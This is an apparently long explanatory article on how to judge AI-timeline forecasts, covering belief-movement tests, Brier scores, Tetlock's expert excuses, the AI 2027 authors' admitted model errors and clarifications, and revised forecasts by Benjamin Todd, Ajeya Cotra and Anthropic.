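- *Uncertainty* is π(1 − π), which is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero when the person is certain.

For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This is because, when a belief goes from π to π′, movement minus uncertainty reduction is (2π − 1)(π − π′). The average of π′ equals π under the no-drift rule, so this difference averages zero. So people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

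Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the belief falls to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

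A hypothetical forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 40%, then 15%, then 50%. The 40% matches what Kokotajlo reportedly believed at launch, and the 50% is the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November 2026, but the 15% is made up.

- The movement so far is 0.25² + 0.35² = 0.185.
- Uncertainty has gone from 0.24 to 0.25, so the forecaster is slightly less certain than at the start.
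- When 2027 ends, the belief will go from 50% to zero or 100%, which adds 0.25 either way.

The total will be 0.435, about 1.8 times the expected 0.24. The excess does not by itself show faulty reasoning, because 0.24 is an average over all the ways events could have gone, and individual sequences vary a lot. In the coin example, a perfect reasoner moves 1.67 times the expected amount half the time.

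Because movement can't be negative, a correct updater who starts at 40% has at most a 5% chance of movement above 0.24 / 0.05 = 4.8. This limit is loose. For a starting belief of 50%, the same argument gives a limit of 5, but Augenblick and Rabin prove a limit of 2.69, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. Even with a limit of 1.31, our forecaster would need about eight more swings between 15% and 50% before the sequence became strong evidence of bad updating. The test also can't show from one sequence that someone moves too little, because a forecaster who never changes a number may be stubborn or may have seen no evidence that mattered.

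The test is more useful with many sequences. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting personal habit. Biases such as overreacting to news or giving too little weight to prior beliefs could cause this excess movement. AI forecasters may well share these biases, but a group average can't show whether a particular revision was an overreaction.

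The test doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however much it swings, can be very likely under some set of beliefs. Moving back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 would be strange for a probability but ordinary for a quantity that could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. Judging a change therefore requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Median dates have the same problem. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the AC covered a little over three years and Lifland's covered 43 years, so a two-year shift would be a big change of mind for Kokotajlo but a small one for Lifland.

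### What a single outcome can show

When 2027 is over, people will be able to score the forecasts about it. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The three forecasts from the illustration would score as follows:

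| Chance given to AGI by the end of 2027 | Score if it arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neither outcome would refute the 40% forecast, since an event given a 40% chance should happen fairly often. The table also shows that it is too early to say whether a move to later dates was an improvement, because the 15% forecast will turn out to be either the best or the worst of the three, depending on the outcome.

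A single outcome can still change how much we should trust one forecaster relative to another. Suppose you equally trust a forecaster who gave a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and a sceptic who gave 10%. If AGI arrives by then, your trust in the first forecaster should rise from 50% to 80%, because they gave that outcome four times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, your trust in them should fall only to 40%, because they still gave that outcome a 60% chance, compared with the sceptic's 90%. AGI not arriving by the end of 2027 would therefore be much weaker evidence against the 40% forecast than its arrival would be against the sceptic's.

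Forecasts can also fail before the final date. If the 1.7x speed-up inferred in November 2026 is real, the August model's forecast of less than 4% gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. That counts against the model more than against its authors, because their own forecasts may have differed from its output.

Checking whether someone's probabilities are generally reliable takes many more results. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the usual standard, calibration, which means that events given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. To tell whether a forecaster's "40%" events happen 40% of the time rather than 20%, you would need roughly 24 independent forecasts. With 24, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 24), or 10 percentage points, which is half the 20-point gap. Forecasts for AGI by 2027, 2028 and 2030 wouldn't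 count as three independent results, because they all depend on when the same event happens.

### "Just off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from political and economic experts and comparing them with what happened. His 2005 book also recorded how the experts explained their failures. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, lists seven defences. The right-hand column below adds what would make each one reasonable:

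| Defence | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|
| The test of the forecast was flawed | The forecaster had stated conditions in advance, and they did not hold |
| An unlikely outside shock interfered | The forecast clearly excluded shocks of that kind |
| It almost happened | There is independent evidence of how close it came |
| The forecast was right but the timing was off | The forecaster had left substantial probability for later dates |
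| The future is hopelessly unpredictable | The original probabilities reflected that |
| It was the right mistake to make | The forecaster had presented it as a precaution, and missing the danger would have cost far more |
| It was bad luck | The forecaster's other predictions have a good record |

Any of these can be true, so using one doesn't prove that an expert is being evasive. Tetlock's evidence of bias came from how experts used them. Collins notes that experts often asked for credit for a near miss, but almost none gave the same credit to rivals whose predictions had also failed.

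Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required distance when their forecasts succeeded but only 19% when they failed, while foxes moved about the same distance in both cases (60% and 59%).

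For example, suppose an expert is 70% confident in a theory. Some event has an 80% chance of happening if the theory is right and a 30% chance if the rival theory is right. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence should fall to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 40%. A typical fox would lower it only to about 52%, and a typical hedgehog to about 64%.

The timing defence needs special care with AGI, because the date is often the main thing the forecaster was predicting. Someone who confidently announced AGI for 2027 can't call the forecast correct if it arrives in 2029. Kokotajlo's position would be different, because his median at launch was 2028. In the lognormal example 2029 has a 14% chance, so arrival in that year would be an ordinary result of the forecast he actually made. Astral Codex Ten published his later median on launch day, which matters because events could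 not yet have given him a reason to claim a later date.

The defence also gets weaker with time. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the AC's arrival ended in April 2030. If he split the remaining 20% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave a later arrival only a 10% chance. If the AC hasn't arrived by April 2030, he will need a better explanation than timing. A deliberate slowdown could be a fair explanation, since his forecast assumed there wouldn't be one.

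Some of the experts Tetlock studied said his questions covered too short a period and long-term trends would eventually prove them right. Collins points out that the hedgehogs' ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be right about those trends. Claiming that AGI will arrive eventually has a similar weakness, since people who expect it in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 can both make that claim.

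Someone who gives AGI the same chance every year can't keep moving the date back indefinitely without lowering that chance. Suppose you start out trusting two views equally, one that gives AGI an 18% chance each year and another that gives it 2%. After 20 months without AGI, your trust in the faster view should fall from 50% to 43%, and after ten years it should be about 14%. As you shift towards the slower view, your median date should move back by more than a year each year. A forecaster who still says "three or four years away" after a decade of waiting has treated each delay as bad timing and hasn't learned from the delays as a whole.

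## Which mistakes did the AI 2027 authors admit, and what did they only clarify?

The AI 2027 authors admitted several errors in the code and graphs behind their forecast. Fixing these and other weaknesses delayed the median forecast from one of their two models by more than two years. They mostly treated complaints about the story's dates as misunderstandings, but conceded they could have displayed their real forecasts more prominently.

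Many of the technical admissions followed a critique that titotal, a computational physicist, posted in June 2025 after reading the model's code and write-up. The authors had offered bounties for finding mistakes, and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland replied in a comment that month. In December, the AI Futures Project published a much longer answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

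### The faster-than-exponential curve

titotal concentrated on the simpler model, which extends METR's trend in time horizons until AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder. Lifland gave a 45% weight to the possibility that horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take:

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

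The total never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. The authors' middle estimate for T was 4.5 months, so the horizon would become infinite after 45 months, around January 2029, even if AI never speeds up research. Lifland's middle estimate for the horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten years, or about 16 doublings from the 15 minutes that AI could manage in early 2025. Those doublings would take 73 months at a steady 4.5 months each, but 37 months if each is 10% quicker than the last.

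titotal objected that the authors had little evidence for this particular curve. Another formula with three adjustable numbers fitted METR's data about equally well, but it gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030, when the authors' type of curve had already reached infinity. titotal also noticed that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. A Reddit user had rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

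The authors replied that anyone who assumes a lower starting horizon should also assume a slower first doubling, because they expect doublings to get easier as AI becomes more capable. By that rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 slower doublings, and the horizon becomes infinite after roughly 160 years. This answers the nanosecond example but doesn't show that the curve is right.

AI 2027 relied on two arguments for expecting AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, to grow faster than exponentially. First, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Second, long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at those should improve at many long tasks at once.

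Neither argument shows when the acceleration begins. To test his intuitions, Lifland estimated how hard the doublings would be at different horizon lengths, then worked out how much acceleration his estimates implied. It was less than in his formula at short horizons and more at long ones. He kept the formula because he couldn't find an equally simple one that fitted better.

The authors admitted only that their original thinking on this point had been "underdeveloped". They rejected the main objection and said 45% had been too low.

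They retracted one supporting argument. In April they had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, about seven months later for GPT-4 but only one for Grok 3, and took this as a sign that the trend was accelerating. titotal pointed out that if the older models had been ready long before their release, the real gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, so progress had been slower than it looked.

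### A bug worth nine months

The model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards to 2022, it gave a speed-up of about 0.6. A value of 1 means AI gives no help, so 0.6 would mean AI had been slowing researchers down.

The cause was a coding error. Lifland's middle estimates were a speed-up of 1.1 in April 2025 and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, measured in AI progress, the code took the geometric mean of the two:

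√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The bug therefore made AI speed up research too early. Fixing it made the model's median date nine months later. Lifland took responsibility and wrote that the bug "should have been caught". This was strictly a correction, because the code had never done what he intended.

The authors made other changes that titotal and Johnson had prompted, and a few smaller ones of their own. With Lifland's inputs, the changes together moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The bug accounts for roughly a third of the 27-month shift. These figures are outputs of the model. Lifland's own median for AGI moved by two years in July 2025, only partly because of the corrections.

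In a June comment, Lifland wrote that the critique was too weak to move the authors' overall median significantly, but he later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. He also apologised for putting a revised model on the website without announcing it. The revised medians were 2029 and 2030, later than those at launch.

The AI Futures Project argued that errors of this size are normal in a young field. As one example, it said that fixing some key inputs in an earlier model by Davidson moves the median from about 2040 to about 2030. The comparison makes the authors look less careless, but it also gives readers a reason not to rely heavily on any single model of this kind.

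### The graph that did not come from the model

The AI 2027 website showed a graph of METR's measurements with a curve rising steeply towards March 2027. When OpenAI released new models soon after the launch, Alexander and Kokotajlo posted versions of the graph in which the new results fell close to the curve. Both presented this as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call".

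titotal found that neither of the authors' models had produced the curve. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier, while the model used 10%. One of the measurements, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stood at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland agreed in June that the graph didn't represent the model well, and apologised. He had meant to replace the curve with a path from the model before launch but ran out of time.

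The authors later found another bug themselves. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon, so the curve climbed too quickly in 2025, although it reached a similar level by the start of 2027. They apologised again and published a new graph that shows the original curve alongside paths from the model.

They denied that the graph had exaggerated the evidence for their forecast. The displayed curve ran above the model's central path in 2025, so new results that reached the curve were well ahead of the model, and they therefore thought they had "understated our case". Such results did favour earlier dates. But Alexander had called the curve AI 2027's prediction, so someone who saw new measurements land on it would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that a tested model had predicted them.

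### The benchmark data

The authors' other model started from a forecast of when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench. Their write-up included a curve fitted to past scores, with a guessed ceiling of 2.0. They put the best human's score at 1.5. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the new curve showed AI almost at the ceiling already and never matching the best human.

titotal also found that the simulation made no use of the fitted curve. Each forecaster had entered a personal range of dates instead. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

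The authors defended both choices. They knew that scores above titotal's ceiling were possible, because METR's reference solutions had achieved them, and they thought forecasters should adjust a trend when they have reason to distrust it. titotal initially accused them of leaving their personal estimates out of the write-up, but withdrew the accusation after they pointed to the table that listed those estimates. The authors agreed that their explanation was unclear and clarified it by adding a sentence saying that the fitted curve had informed their estimates but not determined them.

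The AI 2027 authors made a larger concession about the RE-Bench stage as a whole. They "basically agree" with titotal that it served no purpose, because they could have started from current time horizons. They blamed time pressure and left the stage out of their next model.

Their answers to some of titotal's smaller complaints were a similar mixture:

| Complaint | Response | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
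| The "exponential" case was faster than exponential, because AI sped up research in it too | Added a note that the label ignores this speed-up | Clarification |
| Changing the RE-Bench ceiling could matter a great deal, although the write-up played this down | Specified that the statement covered only the range they had tested | Clarification |
| The authors had not checked the model against the past | Started the new model's simulation in 2012 and compared it with earlier data | Correction |
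| The model was too complicated for so few data points | Kept the extra factors, because they would otherwise have to adjust for them by hand | None |

### Why the next model missed the speed-up

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, reported that the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous one did. A significant reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before coding is fully automated.

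By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought the early speed-up was already large. They inferred from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, their model had given that outcome a less than 4% chance. They wrote that the model "was wrong" and looked for the cause in both its inputs and its structure. They called this analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions.

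The reduced early speed-up is an obvious possible cause, though the authors had changed other parts of the model since December. Fixing the bug in the first model also made the forecast worse in one respect. In that model, the overall pace of progress was the average of the speed for algorithms and the speed for computing power, which was fixed at 1. An overall speed-up of 1.7 therefore required algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast. AI reached that level 38% of the way to a superhuman coder with the bug, and 61% of the way with the intended formula. Lifland was right to fix code that didn't match his intentions, but the fix delayed the kind of speed-up that he now believes arrived early.

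How strongly the miss suggests a fault in the model depends on what the authors believed beforehand. Suppose they had given a 30% chance to a serious structural flaw, and thought a speed-up this large had a 20% chance of happening with such a flaw and a 4% chance without it. After inferring the speed-up, they should raise the chance of a flaw to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.04), or 68%. They would then have good reason to suspect an error before they could identify it.

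The November change in dates was mainly an update, since the authors named METR's new report as the biggest single reason for it. Mowshowitz suspected it was also partly a belated correction. He thought many people who changed their forecasts that month were "fixing their failure to update previously", because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their faster pace. If the authors gave too little weight to those statements in August, their forecast was flawed when they issued it. But outsiders could reasonably doubt the companies' claims, and they had not seen the internal data that METR had.

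Some critics questioned whether AI had caused the speed-up. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests instead that OpenAI and Anthropic may have gained from the same training method at different times. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor in late 2025.

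Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggested that more computing power for experiments had probably helped. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post but became less comfortable with that position as he thought about it.

These explanations matter because the size of the model's failure depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI. The 1.7x figure relies on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of it. If the true share is only a quarter, AI's contribution is about 1.2x, a much smaller surprise, and the authors may have overstated the model's failure.

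### The decision to keep 2027

The authors have not called the story's dates a mistake. Kokotajlo said that delaying the plot by a year to match his later median would hardly have changed its implications. He also said they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. He had mentioned the later median in an interview with the journalist Kevin Roose and "didn't expect people to make such a big deal of this".

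Kokotajlo also had to clarify how the model and the story were related. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, described the timelines model as a rough check on a story that mostly came from the authors' broader judgement. Another commenter reported that people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn this. Kokotajlo thought Habryka's description was partly right but undersold the research. The team had worked on the story and the supporting documents in parallel for months. They had taken the story's figures for computing power directly from one of those documents, and had used the timelines model mainly to test whether 2027 was plausible.

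AI 2027 used the model to check its story, not to generate it. Its authors could therefore accept the technical corrections, which moved the model's median to November 2029, and still regard 2027 as possible, though less likely than before. If the model had generated the story, the new median would have removed the reason for setting it in 2027.

### The dispute over the title

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected more strongly to AI 2027's title than to its model. He said the authors were "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought they had gained short-term attention while hurting other people working on the same problem. He had long disliked people trading predicted AI dates, and he compared the dates to astrological signs.

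Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if he had complained before the launch. The team had not shown him the title because they hadn't yet chosen one when they interviewed him. Yudkowsky acknowledged that staying silent might have been a mistake.

Kokotajlo remembered arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but when he looked up the team's survey of possible titles, he found he had ranked it third, behind "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". He came closest to admitting that the title was a mistake when he said that, in hindsight, only his third choice of these would have been better than "AI 2027". Even that option came with a web address containing the year. He had also used it as an unofficial subtitle when he posted the scenario on LessWrong.

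A participant in the discussion pointed out that the third title would have been misleading in another way, because only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence is like. Most of the scenario describes how and when AI becomes superintelligent.

Habryka defended publicising a near date, arguing that people who believe AGI may arrive so soon should say so loudly, to convey the urgency and to let others hold them accountable if they are wrong. This is a good argument for publishing the forecast, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about the title. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, so a title with only his most likely year made it harder to know which year to hold him to.

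The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought AI 2027's timelines were too aggressive but told its authors not to worry much about the title. He expects nobody to criticize them for the year if, by the end of 2027, AI is obviously on course to transform society, and he thinks calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it isn't. His argument fits these extreme outcomes best. If AI has automated much of its own research by then but AGI is still a year or two away, a later title would have matched events better, and critics could still point to the year the authors chose.

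### What the authors changed on the website

On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph near the top of the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings". They repeated the launch footnote's point about their mode and medians, and wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built. They also linked to their latest forecasts and to an explanation of right-skewed distributions, in which the median is higher than the mode. They didn't change the scenario's title or dates.

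This clarification put information that readers had previously needed to look for in a place where most of them would see it.

Two months later, responding to press reports that had confused different kinds of date, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not reported "our new mode or old medians very prominently". A reader could easily find 2027 as the old mode and a date in the 2030s as the new model's output, and mistake the gap for a change of forecast. The concession counts as a partial correction because it admits a fault in how the authors originally presented both sets of numbers, even though they changed no forecast.

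The new model's website had added to the confusion by opening with dates based on Lifland's inputs. Several newspapers attributed those dates to Kokotajlo, who expected AGI sooner. The authors pointed out that a note in the top-left corner had identified the inputs as Lifland's, but they changed the default to Kokotajlo's. Returning visitors would then have seen earlier dates on the opening screen, even though neither forecaster had changed his mind.

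### Had readers misread the claim, or did the authors soften it?

The evidence suggests that readers misread 2027 as the authors' median forecast. The authors published their later medians at launch, in the footnote and in Alexander's post for Astral Codex Ten. The main graph in their timelines document also included a forecast by another group, FutureSearch, with a median of 2032. Even titotal, one of their harshest critics, wrote in June 2025 that none of the authors regarded 2027 as the median year.

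Less careful readers sometimes missed that the AI 2027 team's own timelines were longer. In *my ai predictions for 2027*, a sceptic imagined drinking eggnog at Christmas 2027 and "gloating about how right I was". A team member replied that the whole team also expected timelines to be longer than 2027, and asked for the date by which the sceptic thought AGI was 50% likely to arrive. Without that date, the sceptic had not stated a real disagreement with the team, since AGI arriving in 2029 would be compatible with both views.

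The website paragraph's account of the original dates only repeated what the authors had published at launch. It could still look like a retreat, because they added it after their medians had moved to 2030 and 2035.

The authors softened their claim about how well the evidence supported the forecast. At launch they described the scenario as "informed by trend extrapolations", and Kokotajlo called it "deeply researched". The scenario included general warnings about guesswork, but the timelines document had no prominent warning of its own. By December 2025 they had added one, saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain.

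Lifland hesitated to add this warning in June, partly because he feared that it would lead people outside his intellectual community to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He admitted that this might be "motivated reasoning", and that he was "plausibly" being hypocritical, since he had been frustrated with other forecasters for not making the same point clear. The AI Futures Project still denies that it overclaimed, and the authors never described the model as rigorously tested. But Lifland had recognised that readers might trust the numbers too much, and he still left the warning out for a time.

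## How have other forecasters revised or defended their dates?

AI 2027 came with a model that outsiders could run and criticise. Most people who forecast AI publish only a few numbers, so their mistakes often stay hidden unless they check their old forecasts. Some have done this, and most of them found that AI had improved faster than they expected. Others have stood by a date that hasn't passed yet, or refuse to give one.

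### Benjamin Todd scores himself

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. Nineteen months later, he checked his numbers in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) and concluded that he had instead underestimated AI progress.

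His March article included informal estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He judged about three of them on track and three or four too slow. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a forecasting panel, and made formal predictions:

| Question | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
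| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

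Todd counted the two benchmark forecasts as misses, since both predicted much slower progress than occurred, and the other three as within his stated ranges. He thinks only his revenue forecast may have been too optimistic.

He did worst on mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar rewards, by December 2027. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026. His forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, far worse than a 50% guess would have scored. Other experts were even further off, with a median date of about 2054 for such a result in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

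Todd named two main mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had also misread benchmark scores by counting percentage points instead of doublings. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, three more doublings bring it to 32%, but adding two points each time brings it only to 10%.

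Todd's misreading was clearly an error when he made it, but splitting the difference between two trends was a reasonable response to uncertainty, even though it turned out badly. He says he had fixed both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

Todd also compared groups of forecasters. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, though Todd thinks only by a little. His rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long.

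Todd's results cover AI's performance on tests and its revenue. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report that put the median date for "transformative AI" at about 2050. She explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the term means AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution, which she took to mean that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

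Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using "biological anchors" such as the human brain and the whole of evolution. She then estimated when somebody would be able to afford it. Training becomes affordable when

spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ computation required in 2020

so an error in any one of these quantities moves the date.

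*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040, and Stein-Perlman (2022) told other forecasters the same week in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra cited surprisingly fast progress, but also a lower bar for what would count as transformative and the possibility of training AI on shorter tasks. She described the changes largely as "updates made from thinking about things more". If so, much of the ten-year shift came from arguments she could have considered in 2020.

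The largest known error in the report was its estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later data and finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation. But she assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Compounded over six years, that is the difference between a fivefold gain and a gain of about 730-fold.

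Cotra had warned in the report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main input. As a commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out, the main study available had found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months. Cotra assumed a doubling time of two and a half years because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a system that has to do many things at once. Even the study's rate would have given a 23-fold gain over six years, which was still far too little.

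Another commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter thought, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. The commenter noted that her 2022 post listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none simply raised that rate. Alexander had become less inclined to suspect social pressure as he looked into it, because Cotra had only one study to work from and most of her other inputs were about right.

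The commenter's list shows that a forecaster can announce a revision, explain it carefully and move the date a long way without changing the least accurate number, though the list can't settle a question about motives.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra now makes shorter-term forecasts, which she can check within months. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Her 20th and 80th percentiles for that task length were 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

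In early March 2026, Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again* on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. For her earlier forecast, she had started from the long-run trend, which implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case the recent trend was faster. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, so she relied partly on other evidence. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

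She did not change another forecast, a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. She had made it in January, and several forecasters had told her it was too high, but after the February results it seemed about right to her again.

In August she scored ten more predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five areas, she had chosen an easier task she thought AI had an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave a 20% chance.

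| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a strong player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival quality: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure: not done |
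| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a publishable paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

With these probabilities, she should have expected AI to reach five of the ten milestones by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had reached three or four, depending on how strictly she counted. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on track.

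Cotra doesn't think this should automatically raise her probability of extreme outcomes, because she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, and such tasks are also unusually easy for AI. Of the tasks on her list, AI is furthest from being able to plan a wedding, where reliability and judgement matter more.

### Anthropic's early-2027 prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By "powerful AI" it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks.

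Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to turn this into a claim that people could check. In late 2025 he wrote Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, where he inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- Advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would.
- Do nearly all the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any given company in most relevant fields.
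- Do the great majority of remote white-collar jobs.

Greenblatt would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could not do these things at the start of July 2027. He thinks the first is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic had never stated a probability, so he assumed about 50% for its forecast, because "we expect" suggests more than that but Amodei had elsewhere used weaker words such as "could". He thought one failure at those odds shouldn't count heavily against Anthropic, but that it would be very important for the people who made the prediction to admit it. Someone who trusts both forecasts equally today should give Anthropic's 89% of their trust if powerful AI arrives on time, and 35% if it doesn't.

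Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Greenblatt believed that this hadn't happened, though he thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. Claude was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff kept, yet some of them reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

Because Anthropic had given no other intermediate predictions, Greenblatt wrote a timeline for the company by compressing the one in AI 2027. In this timeline, AI would usually complete a day's engineering work by March 2026, two weeks' work by June and many months' work by September. It would fully automate research engineering in December.

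He suggested halving METR's time horizons to estimate how AI does on a company's own engineering tasks. That turns the 12 hours METR measured in February 2026 into six, close to the one working day Anthropic needed in March to stay on the timeline. Even Cotra's raised guess of 100 hours by the end of the year becomes 50, well short of the two working weeks, or 80 hours, that Anthropic needed by June.

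Anthropic has published figures on how much of its own research it has automated. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The rise is steep, but the first item on Greenblatt's list requires AI to do all of this work.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like the early-2027 prediction. That deadline hasn't passed, so Anthropic hasn't had to acknowledge a missed forecast.

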